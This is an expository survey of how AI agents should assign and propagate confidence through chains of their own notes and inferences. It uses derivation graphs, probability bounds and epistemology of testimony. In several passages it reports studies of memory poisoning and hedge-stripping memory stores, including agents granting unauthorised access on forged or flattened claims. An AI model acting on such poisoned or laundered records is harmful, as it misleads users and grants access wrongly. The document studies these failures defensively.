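# How Justification Should Propagate Through Chains of Model-Generated Inferences

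## Claims, premises and the two questions about their standing

Propagation of justification is the passing of evidential support from premises to the conclusions drawn from them. Philosophers, statisticians and database researchers have worked on it for decades. It became a practical matter in AI when language models began to reason from text that they or other models had written.

An AI agent is a language model that works through a long task in steps, running code, searching for documents and writing notes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the agent returns to a question, it often reads its own summary instead of the original document. It then adds its conclusion to the notes, and that conclusion becomes a premise for the next conclusion.

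*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes a research agent that works this way. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it runs in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it performs up to ten data analyses and literature searches, writes summaries of the results into a shared store, and uses that store to choose the next tasks. Every statement in its final reports cites a paper or a piece of code. Outside experts checked 102 statements from three reports. They confirmed 85.5% of those based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted results. The last figure is rough, since it works out at 11 of 19 statements, and interpretation is harder than reporting in any case. Still, the experts confirmed the statements furthest from the sources least often, even though these carried citations like the rest.

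Errors in notes also tend to persist. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) follows individual facts through chains in which each agent leaves a note for its successor. Wrong statements were rare, making up 6% of the facts in late notes with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 4% with its GPT-6 Astra. But when a note stated a fact wrongly, the next note repeated the error in 60% of cases with Sol and 49% with Astra, and corrected it in only 16% and 20%.

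A claim here is any statement that a system stores or asserts and may later use as a premise. Its standing is the evidential status the system assigns to it, which may be a probability, a label such as "accepted" or "not accepted", or both. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Autonomous Research Agents* that a reused memory is itself a claim, because an agent that acts on a stored fact asserts that the fact still holds and that it had a legitimate origin.

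### Confidence and withdrawal

A system needs to determine how confident to be in a derived claim now and which claims to give up when a premise fails. One number per claim can express confidence, but it cannot identify the claims to withdraw. Suppose two notes each have a confidence of 0.9, one because of a clinical trial and the other because of a hospital registry. If the journal retracts the trial, the system should give up the first note and keep the second, but it cannot tell them apart from their identical numbers.

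In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, the philosophers Pollock and Gillies argue that a theory of belief revision cannot work if it looks only at the set of beliefs and the logical relations between them, because revision also depends on the arguments behind the beliefs. On the rival view, it does not matter how a belief was reached. A set of beliefs is acceptable as long as it is coherent, and a revision should change as little of it as possible. That view has an awkward result for an agent with a large store of notes. A conclusion from a discredited trial may be consistent with everything else in the store, in which case the agent would keep it.

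*Truth for Believable AI* (2026) proposes an agent design that includes this separation. A claim's confidence and type of origin together determine how firmly the agent words it. Only specific triggers, never low confidence alone, put a claim into the state "wrong, revising".

Medical researchers have measured how conclusions change when premises fail. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from them. They recomputed 3,902 meta-analyses (statistical poolings of several trials) without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Meta-analyses with fewer trials were more likely to change. Most of the pooled results kept both their direction and their significance, so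 discarding every result that used a retracted trial would have thrown away a good deal of sound evidence.

Leaving a review uncorrected after a retraction can carry its errors into guidelines. Evidence from 68 reviews with distorted conclusions had gone into 157 guideline documents, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. Research agents run the same risk because, as Ding and colleagues point out, an agent that has stored a retracted result will retrieve it with full confidence, and nothing in the usual pipeline flags the retraction.

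### A small derivation

Consider an agent that is reviewing a blood-pressure drug. It has two evidence roots, meaning items that do not themselves derive from other claims. Root A is a trial report, which the agent trusts at 0.9. Root B is a hospital registry, which it trusts at 0.8. A root "holds" if it is sound enough to bear the conclusions that rest on it. From these the agent derives four claims:

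- c1, "the drug lowers blood pressure", follows from A alone and also from B alone.
- c2, "the effect grows with dose", follows from A.
- c3, "a higher dose would lower it further", follows from c1 and c2 together.
- c4, "most registry patients would benefit from a higher dose", follows from c3 and B together.

Roots and claims can be drawn as points in a directed graph, with an arrow from each premise to its conclusion. This is called a derivation graph, and the part of it that leads from the roots to a claim is the claim's provenance. The graph must also show which premises belong to the same step, because c1 and c3 each have two incoming arrows, but c1 needs only one of its premises while c3 needs both.

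Each step has a reliability, the probability that its conclusion is correct when its premises are correct. We set this to 1 for now, so only the roots are uncertain. We also assume that A and B are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't change the probability that the other does. The probability that both hold is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The other cases follow in the same way.

| Roots that hold | Probability | Claims with support |
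|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.72 | c1, c2, c3, c4 |
| A only | 0.18 | c1, c2, c3 |
| B only | 0.08 | c1 |
| neither | 0.02 | none |

A support set is a set of roots that together suffice for a claim. Claim c1 has two support sets, A alone and B alone. Claims c2 and c3 each have one, A alone, and the only support set for c4 contains both A and B. The support probability of a claim is the probability that at least one of its support sets holds. Adding up the probabilities of the rows in which each claim appears gives 0.98 for c1, 0.90 for c2 and c3, and 0.72 for c4.

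The second route to c1 matters more than the increase from 0.90 to 0.98 suggests. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) planted wrong values in the memory of an assistant that answers questions about past conversations and images, and compared the results with those of harmless edits to the same notes. The failure rate rose by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory held the fact, and by 10 when other notes or images still supported the right answer. Across all the planted wrong values, 97% of the wrong answers quoted the corrupted note as evidence, so a citation did not indicate that an answer was correct. The experiment planted one error at a time and left the other notes clean, and a second note with the same error would not have given this protection.

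### Truth, justification and support

A claim can be true without any justification. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) imagine a man whose phobia makes him believe there is a poisonous snake under his bed. Unknown to him, one has escaped from the zoo and is lying there. His belief is true, but only by accident, because he has no good reason for it. They stress that justification is a relation in which one thing justifies another.

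Atkinson and Peijnenburg also state a minimum condition for this relation. If Y justifies X, then P(X | Y) must be greater than P(X | not Y), where P(X | Y), read "the probability of X given Y", is the probability that X holds among the cases in which Y holds. They treat this condition as necessary but not sufficient. A premise that raises the probability of a claim from 1% to 2% meets it, but nobody should accept the claim on that basis.

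Support probability differs from the probability that a claim is true. If the trial report is unsound, c2 loses its support, but the drug's effect may still grow with dose. Suppose the probability that it does, given an unsound report, is 0.3. Then the probability that c2 is true is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, while its support probability is still 0.90. The extra 0.03 depends on background knowledge about such drugs, which the derivation graph does not contain. As long as the steps are certain, the probability that a claim is true is at least as high as its support probability.

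Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, drew this distinction for the Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival to ordinary probability. He argued that the theory's degrees of belief are "probabilities of provability", meaning the chance that the available evidence is enough to prove a claim. A claim and its negation can both score zero, because the evidence may prove neither. Pearl doubted that this is usually the right number to act on. An engineer with a broken circuit normally needs the probability that a component is faulty more than the probability that nothing else could explain the failure. Support is the relevant quantity, though, for deciding what to keep in a store of notes, because that decision depends on whether the agent still has grounds for a claim.

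### How evidence changes a probability

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a claim, and it is simplest when stated in odds. A probability of 0.8 equals odds of 4 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

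*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), which dates from the expert systems of the 1980s, uses two urns to show where this becomes tricky. The first urn holds one white ball and two black ones, and the second holds two white balls and one black. Someone has one of the urns and cannot look inside. The odds start even, and drawing a black ball has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 to 1/3, or 2, in favour of the first urn, so the odds become 2 to 1. If they put the ball back and draw black again, the ratio is again 2 and the odds rise to 4 to 1.

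If the first ball is not put back, the strength of the evidence from a second draw depends on the first. After one black ball, a second black ball shows for certain which urn it is, since the other urn had only one. After a white ball, a black ball is weak evidence, with a ratio of just 2. Multiplying fixed ratios works only under conditional independence, which means that once it is given which urn it is, one draw must not affect the chances of the next.

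MYCIN, a medical expert system, was criticized for attaching a number to each if-then rule and combining the numbers locally. The weight of an uncertain rule depends on what the system already knows, whereas a valid rule in strict deduction stays valid whatever else is added. The weight of an agent's note also depends on what is already known. If a note merely copies an earlier one, it would read the same whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio given the earlier note is 1.

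### Why 0.98 times 0.90 is the wrong sum

The claim c3 needs both c1 and c2. In the table, c3 is supported in every case where A holds, and those cases add up to 0.90. A system that stores only a number beside each note is likely to multiply the numbers for c1 and c2 instead, which gives 0.882 (0.98 × 0.90).

The general rule for two claims is P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X). Multiplying P(X) by P(Y) is a shortcut that works when X and Y are independent, but c1 and c2 are not, because both can rest on A. Whenever c2 has support, c1 does too, so the correct calculation is 0.90 × 1. The shortcut double-counts the risk that A fails, once through c2 and again as part of the doubt about c1.

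An error of 0.018 hardly matters by itself, but it carries into the next multiplication, which gives c4 a value of 0.882 × 0.8 = 0.7056 instead of the correct 0.72. The shortcut can also overestimate. If two notes both restate the trial report and the system treats them as separate grounds for c2, it will compute 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 for a claim that deserves 0.90. Multiplication is sometimes right, but the numbers alone don't show when. With c3 at its proper value, 0.90 × 0.8 gives exactly 0.72 for c4, because c3 rests on A alone and A is independent of B.

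Database researchers met the same problem in tables with uncertain entries. *Faster Query Answering in Probabilistic Databases using Read-Once Functions* (2010) gives Fuhr and Rölleke's names for two ways of handling it. "Intensional" evaluation keeps the full expression in terms of the roots, which for c3 is "(A or B) and A", and computes the probability at the end. "Extensional" evaluation combines probabilities at each step, which is fast, and correct where the right independences hold. Exact evaluation can take a lot of computation. The table above has four rows, but one for 30 roots would have more than a billion, so general methods for shared premises try to avoid listing every case.

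### What a propagation rule has to deliver

A propagation rule takes a derivation graph and the probabilities of its roots, and returns a standing for every claim. The drug example is small enough to work out by hand, so it can be used to test a rule.

- With A at 0.9, B at 0.8 and certain steps, the support probabilities must come out at 0.98, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.72, in whatever order the system processes its notes.
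- If A fails, then c2, c3 and c4 lose their support, while c1 stays and drops to 0.80. If B fails instead, only c4 goes, and c1 drops to 0.90.
- A note that repeats what A already supports must leave the numbers alone. A new and independent root for c2 should raise c2, and c3 and c4 with it.
- Steps with a reliability below 1 must lower the standing of what follows from them, and the rule has to allow for steps that go wrong together because the same model carried them out.
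- "No support left" must remain distinct from "false".

The rule must also take little enough computation to run on a store of thousands of notes, which is in tension with the demand for exact values. All of this assumes an accurate graph, but an agent that records its own reasons may record the wrong ones. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) credits truth maintenance and related database methods with settling how to propagate retractions, but only "given correct justifications".

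## What a model's earlier output counts for as a premise

The two evidence roots in the drug example are documents, but a model wrote many of the premises in an agent's store. The agent may have asked a second model whether the drug's effect grows with dose, or it may find a week-old note in which it guessed that the effect does. A system can treat such an output as an observation, as evidence of limited weight, or as no evidence, and the choice affects every claim that rests on the output.

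### How a guess becomes a fact

Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to extract facts from conversations and save them. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, fed both products casual remarks, such as that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Both turned each remark into a flat, dated statement every time, while a control store that kept the remarks word for word never did. Agents that controlled access to a computer system then read the flat statements and gave Alice permissions she should not have had.

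Kwon also gave five models the false claim directly, in different wordings. When the claim was stated without a hedge or source, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests, a figure that reflects the mix of requests in the test. Attributing the claim to a forged "system of record" made no difference. Adding "probably" cut the rate to zero on two Claude models and to between 24% and 40% on the other three. "Reportedly" had almost no effect on any of the five, although the newer GPT-5.4 discounted most hearsay. In these tests the models responded to how confident a sentence sounded and largely ignored where the claim came from, so a store that deletes the hedge removes the only warning that would have affected their decisions.

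An agent can wrongly grant requests even without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a session the agent never saw. Both products kept her promotion as a fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with one product and 75% with the other.

Ordinary summaries can lose doubt in the same way. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational expressions of uncertainty, while formal ones increased by a smaller amount. Tool calls lose doubt because of their format. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a call contains one tool name and one set of arguments, so a model that nearly chose another tool sends the same call as a model that had no doubt.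 When they passed a signal of uncertainty along with the decision, overconfidence fell in every downstream model they tested.

In the drug example, "the effect may grow with dose, going by similar drugs" would become "the effect grows with dose". That wording is identical to claim c2, which the agent should base on the trial report.

### Semantic laundering and the self-licensing theorem

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines the warrant of a proposition as a pair ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the set of observations that ground it and I is the set of inference rules that lead from those observations to it. A step is "epistemically relevant" only if it adds new observations or new validated rules. Mathematical derivations and verified algorithms count as validated rules, but generation by a language model does not.

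Semantic laundering occurs when a proposition with weak warrant gains strong warrant by crossing a boundary, such as a tool call, without any epistemically relevant step. The proposition may well be true. Romanchuk and Bondar compare the result to the philosopher Edmund Gettier's cases, in which someone has a justified true belief but the justification has no connection to what makes the belief true.

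Their main example is an "expert" tool that is really a prompt to another language model. The agent asks it to assess a risk, the tool returns "high risk", and the framework files this answer exactly as it would file the result of a database query. To prevent that, they sort tools into three classes:

- Observers return the state of the external world, as a sensor or a database query does. Their results can serve as observations.
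- Computations transform existing observations deterministically, for example by sorting them. Their results can serve as observations too.
- Generators produce propositions, as language models do. Their results cannot serve as observations.

The "theorem of inevitable self-licensing" concerns architectures that ignore these classes. It makes three assumptions:

1. Agent outputs and tool outputs belong to one type of proposition, P, and the architecture treats them as interchangeable.
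2. The architecture accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever the class of the tool.
3. A function A gives each proposition a status (assertive, conditional or refusal), and propositions from a language model may influence it.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that circular justification is inevitable under these assumptions. The agent generates a proposition p1 and calls a tool, which passes p1 to a second model and returns its answer, p2. The architecture accepts p2 as an observation because it came from a tool, and p2 then influences the status A(p1). But p2 is of the same type as p1 and was produced by the same kind of process, so generated text has helped to justify generated text. A stronger second model would not change this. They limit the result to architectures that meet the three assumptions, which they consider the dominant pattern in current frameworks. This kind of laundering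 cannot happen if the architecture labels generators and keeps their results out of O.

### What the theorem leaves open

The argument is sound as a criticism of record-keeping, because an agent that gives a model's opinion and a sensor reading the same label can't later tell which of its claims rest on anything outside itself.

The proof does not show that a model's output is never evidence. Under the first assumption, a database result also belongs to P, so if a shared type were enough for circularity, a database result that bore on p1 would be circular too. The proof therefore depends on the phrase "same epistemic process", which covers very different cases. The proof does not distinguish a second model that agrees with whatever it receives, which adds no evidence, from one that tends to answer "no" when p1 is false, which adds some. How much the latter adds depends on whether the two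 models make the same mistakes.

The definitions already contain the stronger conclusion, because they allow only new observations and validated rules to raise warrant. Romanchuk and Bondar defend this restriction by rejecting coherence and good argument as grounds for belief. That is reasonable, but reliability is a different property, which people can measure from outside by comparing a model's answers with known facts. The definitions also seem to miss a kind of observation. When a model writes "the drug's effect grows with dose," the sentence is not an observation, but the event of the model writing it is, and a log can record that event with certainty. Whether the event is good evidence about the drug is an empirical question.

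Sorting tools into classes also misses a common case. A database query counts as an observer even when the database is the agent's own memory and holds its earlier guesses. *Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026), a companion proposal submitted to the body that sets internet standards, addresses this by tying a statement's status to its content and requiring the label "inferred" on any tool output that contains text from a language model.

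### Outputs as testimony or instrument readings

On the rival view, a model's earlier output is evidence like any other, such as a witness's testimony or a thermometer reading, and its weight is its likelihood ratio.

Suppose the agent has no trial report and asks a model whether the drug's effect grows with dose. From background knowledge about such drugs, the probability is 0.3, which is odds of 3 to 7. On comparable questions with known answers, the model said "yes" in 80% of the cases where that was correct and in 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the odds become 12 to 7 and the probability 0.63. A "no" would have lowered it to 0.10. The value of a "yes" depends heavily on how often the model says it wrongly:

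| "Yes" when true | "Yes" when false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 0.30 |

An architecture that records the answer as an observation would put the claim near 1, and one that excludes generators entirely would leave it at 0.30. The derivation graph can do better by recording "the model answered yes" as a root and linking it to the claim with a step of reliability 0.63. That figure depends on the claim's starting probability as well as on the model. If the starting probability had been 0.5, the same answer would have given 0.80. An answer that only restates a trial report from the prompt adds nothing to root A, just like a copied note.

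When the prompt does not contain the answer, the model has to draw on its parameters, the numbers set during training, to answer correctly. *Truth for Believable AI* reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, named 45 of 60 capital cities correctly without any document to consult, which it could not have done by guessing. An output can therefore bring in information that no root in the graph contains. But Romanchuk and Bondar are right that an audit of such an answer ends at "patterns in model weights". The agent can estimate how far to trust the answer but cannot trace its source. If the model learned about the drug from a trial that a journal has since retracted, the agent cannot discover the retraction from the graph.

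The weight has to come from a track record, because fluency is a poor guide. In the same experiment, the model gave an out-of-date capital with an average probability of 0.94 per token. When the system used these token probabilities to decide how strongly to word its claims, it worded a correct claim more strongly than an incorrect one only 41% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Using the agreement among repeated answers instead raised this to 66%. The experiment covered only 60 facts, too few to distinguish either figure from chance with confidence.

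Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) are more sceptical. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that language models form no beliefs and produce true and false sentences by the same process, so plausibility stands in for judgement. But the likelihood ratio doesn't require the source to have beliefs, and a thermometer has none either. Their objection is stronger when an agent moves to a new kind of question. A thermometer's physics gives some reason to expect it to work in the next room, but a model's good record on capital cities is little evidence that it will be right about drug doses.

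Philosophers have not settled whether to treat a model's output as testimony, an instrument reading, or neither. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both comparisons. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, sees an intrinsic problem with the category of instrument-based beliefs. When computing an output's standing, the label matters less than the default standing it gives a model with no track record.

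### Transmitting and generating justification

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main positions on that default. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker is reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on testimony. Non-reductionists such as Tyler Burge hold that people have a presumptive right to believe what they hear unless they have a reason not to.

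The likelihood ratio is a reductionist tool, so it has a familiar problem of reductionism. Checking one speaker by relying on another leads to a circle or a regress. Measuring a model's reliability therefore requires, at some point, answers that did not come from models.

Kwon's agents behaved more like non-reductionists towards their own notes, accepting confident statements by default. This policy is safe only to the extent that the hearer has access to reasons for doubt. The word "probably" is such a reason, and the memory products had removed it before the agents read the note.

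Philosophers also disagree about whether testimony can only pass justification on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Burge and several others hold that nobody in a chain of speakers can know something by testimony unless the first speaker knew it in some other way. On this view, a note copied ten times cannot be better than the original.

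Jennifer Lackey disagrees. Her best-known counterexample is a teacher who privately believes in creationism but faithfully teaches her pupils evolution from good sources. The pupils come to know something the teacher does not believe. On her account, what they learn depends on the reliability of the statement, not on the speaker's state of mind. This supports treating model outputs as evidence, because it does not require a model to believe or know anything. It does not help the ten copies, since they vary with the original note and not with the facts.

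The same question arises for memory. Burge holds that memory preserves the justification a belief already had. Lackey argues that it can sometimes yield more, as when a person learns something despite a misleading reason to doubt it, and the doubt later goes away. Suppose the agent derives c2 from the trial report after reading a false rumour that the journal will retract it. When the agent learns that the rumour is false, c2 returns to 0.90 without any new evidence about dose. Whichever philosopher is right, the agent can recalculate this value if it kept a derivation graph, but not if it stored only the lowered number.

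### Conclusions whose evidence is gone

People forget most of their reasons for what they believe. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that this is normal and rational, because minds are limited and anyone who had to remember every justification would have to abandon most beliefs. On his account, a person may keep a belief after forgetting the evidence for it, but should give it up if they come to think the evidence was bad.

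Storage is much less of a constraint for software, and Harman's rule works poorly for an agent that has lost its reasons. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that verify software and other objects before publishing them. A library might pass because the model it uses passed, and the model's pass depended on a valid signing key. Weeks later, a notice of the key's revocation arrives. It mentions only the key, and the agent's memory still holds the accurate record that the library passed.

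When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the objects affected by a failure further up the chain. When it decided from memory alone and the notes it retrieved didn't mention the failed item, it published 645 of 657 such objects. It had good reason to drop its earlier verdict, but nothing in its context connected the key to the library.

The rate fell from 62% to 0.3% when each verdict was recorded with the exact items it depended on and marked as unsettled once any of them failed. When the dependencies came up in a different conversation from the verdict, the rate was between 9.4% and 22.1%. The best time to record a reason is evidently when the agent draws the conclusion, while the reason is still available.

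A note can still be useful after its reasons are lost. If nine in ten notes of its kind turn out to be right, the agent can rate it at about 0.9. But the agent can't determine from this rating alone whether to withdraw the note when a source fails.

Sometimes the reasons for a conclusion still stand but the circumstances change. In *SCAFFOLD*, Cho and Gupta (2026) propose that old evidence remains usable in a new setting only if every premise linking it to the claim still holds there. If the agent can't tell, the evidence counts as unresolved. They imagine an invoicing program that has passed 12 checks when a new version of its tax library changes how amounts are rounded. The three tax checks need repeating, while the other nine still support the narrow claims they tested. The proposal has no experiments behind it, and it fails if the list of premises is incomplete. For example, if a backup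 test's premises omitted "the file can be restored", the test would still count as valid after an upgrade that broke restoring.

### Gating assertions by origin

Several designs use the origin of a claim to limit what an agent may say. In Romanchuk's proposal, an agent with strong factual grounds may make a categorical recommendation, an agent with weak grounds may make only a conditional statement, and an agent with no grounds must decline. An agent's own output may never serve as grounds for its claims.

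*Truth for Believable AI* uses a finer table that combines origin with confidence:

| Origin of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | decline | tentative | assert |
| Retrieved document | tentative | fairly sure | assert |
| Inference | decline | tentative | fairly sure |
| User's statement | tentative | fairly sure | fairly sure |

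On questions about capitals and continents, the system confidently asserted a falsehood in 1.8% of cases, against 8.7% for a version that asserted everything. It also answered fewer questions, 83% instead of 93%. Most of the improvement came from the confidence bands, because a version that ignored origin reached 3.1%, and the difference between that version and the full system fell short of the margin set in advance. The cap on inferences and user statements also had a drawback. Answers in the "fairly sure" category were 97% correct, and nearly all of them were inferences made with a simple rule that maps capitals to continents. Such a rule deserves more trust than a model's free-form reasoning, but a single "inference" category treats them the same.

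The table allows confident assertion from parameters alone, but *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) rules this out. In its design, a "model prior" can become a hypothesis but never an observed event or an attributed report, however often the agent stores and retrieves it. A check before release blocks statements that lack admitted evidence. In 24 hand-written cases, the check let none of the 19 unsafe statements through unqualified and kept all five legitimate ones, while two simpler rules let through 19 and 18 of the unsafe statements. These cases tested the rules without a language model. He and Yu cover only statements about the agent, its user and people they deal with. The strictness makes sense there because a model's parameters are unlikely to contain what a particular user asked for last Tuesday, though they may well contain the capital of France.

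Retrieval systems can apply a similar restriction earlier. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a claim as a fact only if it points to a verbatim passage. On BEAM-100K, a test with very long conversations, their system scored 48.3 on average and the next best scored 40.7. For recognizing when to abstain, the scores were 37.5 and 25.0. Their system also searches memory differently, so the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to labeling claims by type. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) also separates facts locked to a source from inferences that the agent may revise, and *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) recommends keeping records of past episodes apart from the lessons a model draws from them.

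Labels alone may not be enough if a model has to interpret them. When Kwon attached an "unverified" tag to the confident records, the agents still granted more than a third of the requests wrongly on average. An instruction to distrust the record stopped the wrong grants, but when the record was correct, it also made the agents refer every decision elsewhere. Rewriting the extraction prompt to keep the speaker's hedges worked better, reducing wrong grants from 45% to 10% without changing confident statements. With a reliable staff directory to consult as well, the three models tested decided every case correctly.

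## How confidence changes along a single chain

After an agent decides how far to trust its starting material, any step in its reasoning can still go wrong. The simplest case is a chain without branches, in which each claim rests only on the one before it. In the drug example, the step from trial report A to claim c2, "the effect grows with dose", is a short chain. From c2 the agent might infer something about how the drug works, then something about a related drug, and so on. Suppose it takes 20 such steps, each with a reliability of 0.98, and starts from a document that is certain. The last claim then has a standing of 0.67, 0.60 or 0.98, depending on the rule.

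### The product of the steps

The product rule multiplies the reliabilities of all the steps, and an uncertain root adds one more factor. For this chain of 20 steps, the probability that every step goes right is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, provided that each step is 98% reliable when all the earlier steps went right.

Testing each step separately may not show how often a model would complete a whole chain without an error. Suppose researchers have 100 tasks of 20 steps each, and they test every step on its own by giving the model the correct premise. The model fails each step on 2 of the 100 tasks. It would complete 98 tasks without an error if the failures all fall on the same two tasks, but only 60 if they fall on 40 different tasks. Multiplying the 20 success rates of 98% predicts about 67, which is the expected number if failures at different steps are independent.

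Any of the three figures could be right, depending on how the steps' failures are related. If several steps tend to fail on the same hard tasks, the product is too low. It is too high if the failures coincide less often than they would by chance, though there is less reason to expect that of a model.

### Adams's bound

The figure of 0.60 comes from a theorem about valid arguments, meaning arguments whose conclusion cannot be false if all the premises are true. The uncertainty U of a claim is 1 minus its probability. The uncertainty of a valid conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

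U(C) ≤ U(A1) + U(A2) + … + U(An)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes, but the result is usually named after Ernest Adams, who built a logic of uncertain premises on it.

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) explains the main step of the proof with a matchbox. The box has length 1, and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 have to fit into it lengthwise. End to end they would measure 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, and the overlap stands for the probability that both are true. The conclusion of a valid argument is true whenever both premises are, so its probability is also at least 0.7. A third premise can be added by treating the overlap as one match and the new premise as the other, and repeating this step covers any number of premises.

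The matches happen to have the same values as roots A and B. Claim c4 needs both roots, and its support probability of 0.72 assumed that they are independent. Without that assumption, the probability is between 0.70 and 0.80. The upper bound is the overlap when the shorter match lies entirely alongside the longer one.

In the 20-step chain, the uncertainty is in the steps, not the premises. Kyburg (2013), in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, shows that a reasoner can in principle move all of it into the premises, which makes the argument deductively valid. Each step becomes a premise of the form "if the earlier claim is right, so is the later one". If each step is 0.98 reliable, each of these premises has an uncertainty of at most 0.02. The total for all twenty is at most 0.40, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.60. Kyburg objects that people do not argue this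 way and that the method takes a lot of computation, but finding a bound for a single chain requires only addition.

Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, add that the bound cannot be improved without further information. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs all of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion exactly as uncertain as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or certainly false if that sum exceeds 1. If each step has a probability of 0.98, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls to zero after 50 steps.

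| Steps at 0.98 | Adams's bound | Product | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

For five steps, the bound and the product are nearly equal, so it matters little whether errors are independent when an agent keeps its chains short.

Measuring the steps within whole chains gives a better guarantee than testing them one at a time. Suppose that, within the chains, each step reaches a correct claim in 98% of the cases where its premise is correct. The probability of each claim is then at least 0.98 times that of the claim before it, because the two are true together with that probability. After 20 steps, the last claim has a probability of at least 0.67, and this bound does not require the steps to be independent. Adams and Levine note that products can replace sums in this way when the premises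 are conditionals with conditional probabilities.

### Pollock's weakest link

In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, Pollock (2001) rejects using the probability calculus to work out how justified a conclusion is. Under his weakest-link principle, an argument is only as strong as its weakest step or least justified premise. A chain of steps at 0.98 each therefore has a strength of 0.98, whether it has 20 steps or 2,000.

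Pollock argues mainly from how people actually reason. If 100 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.37. On that basis, nobody could be justified in drawing a conclusion from them jointly. Yet an engineer will use 100 independent measurements to calculate the size of a bridge girder. Pollock assumes that deduction from justified beliefs always produces justified beliefs, so adding premises cannot lower the justification of the conclusion below that of the weakest premise. He extends the principle to fallible steps by rewriting them much as Kyburg does. The reasoner supposes P, infers Q, and concludes "if P then Q". This conditional rests on no premises, so it is as strong as the step itself, and the rest of the argument is deduction.

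A conclusion can use many premises without depending on each of them, so the engineer's practice does not really conflict with probability. Adams and Levine give the example of a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say that they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are Democrats, but reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The first conclusion needs all 1,000 answers, whose uncertainties add up to 10, so Adams's bound guarantees nothing. The second can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. A refined version of the theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, therefore divides the uncertainty of each of these answers by 30. The conclusion's uncertainty is then at most 0.21, and far less if the errors are independent. The girder is probably a similar case, since it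 only has to be strong enough, and with a safety margin it will be even if a few measurements are off.

The minimum also doesn't measure how likely the agent is to be wrong, which the agent needs to know when deciding whether to recommend a higher dose. After 20 steps at 0.98 each, the minimum is still 0.98, but the probability that at least one step has failed is about one in three if errors are independent. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022) considers using the minimum to test whether an inference from uncertain premises is valid, but instead requires the conclusion to be at least as probable as some of the premises taken together.

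The weakest-link rule takes little computation and works with shared premises. In the drug example, when the steps are certain, it gives the correct 0.90 for c2 and c3, because taking the minimum cannot count the doubt about the trial report twice. But it gives 0.80 instead of 0.72 for c4, and 0.90 instead of 0.98 for c1.

The low figure for c1 follows from another of Pollock's principles, that separate arguments for a claim do not add up. If two undefeated arguments support a claim, he gives it the strength of the stronger one. In his example, Brown reports that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, and Smith then reports the same. Pollock argues that whether the second report strengthens the claim depends on the speakers. It does if people speak independently, but it weakens the claim if people tend to confirm each other's statements only when those statements are made up. The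 support from both reports together depends on how often a claim is true when both people assert it, and no formula can derive this from their separate records.

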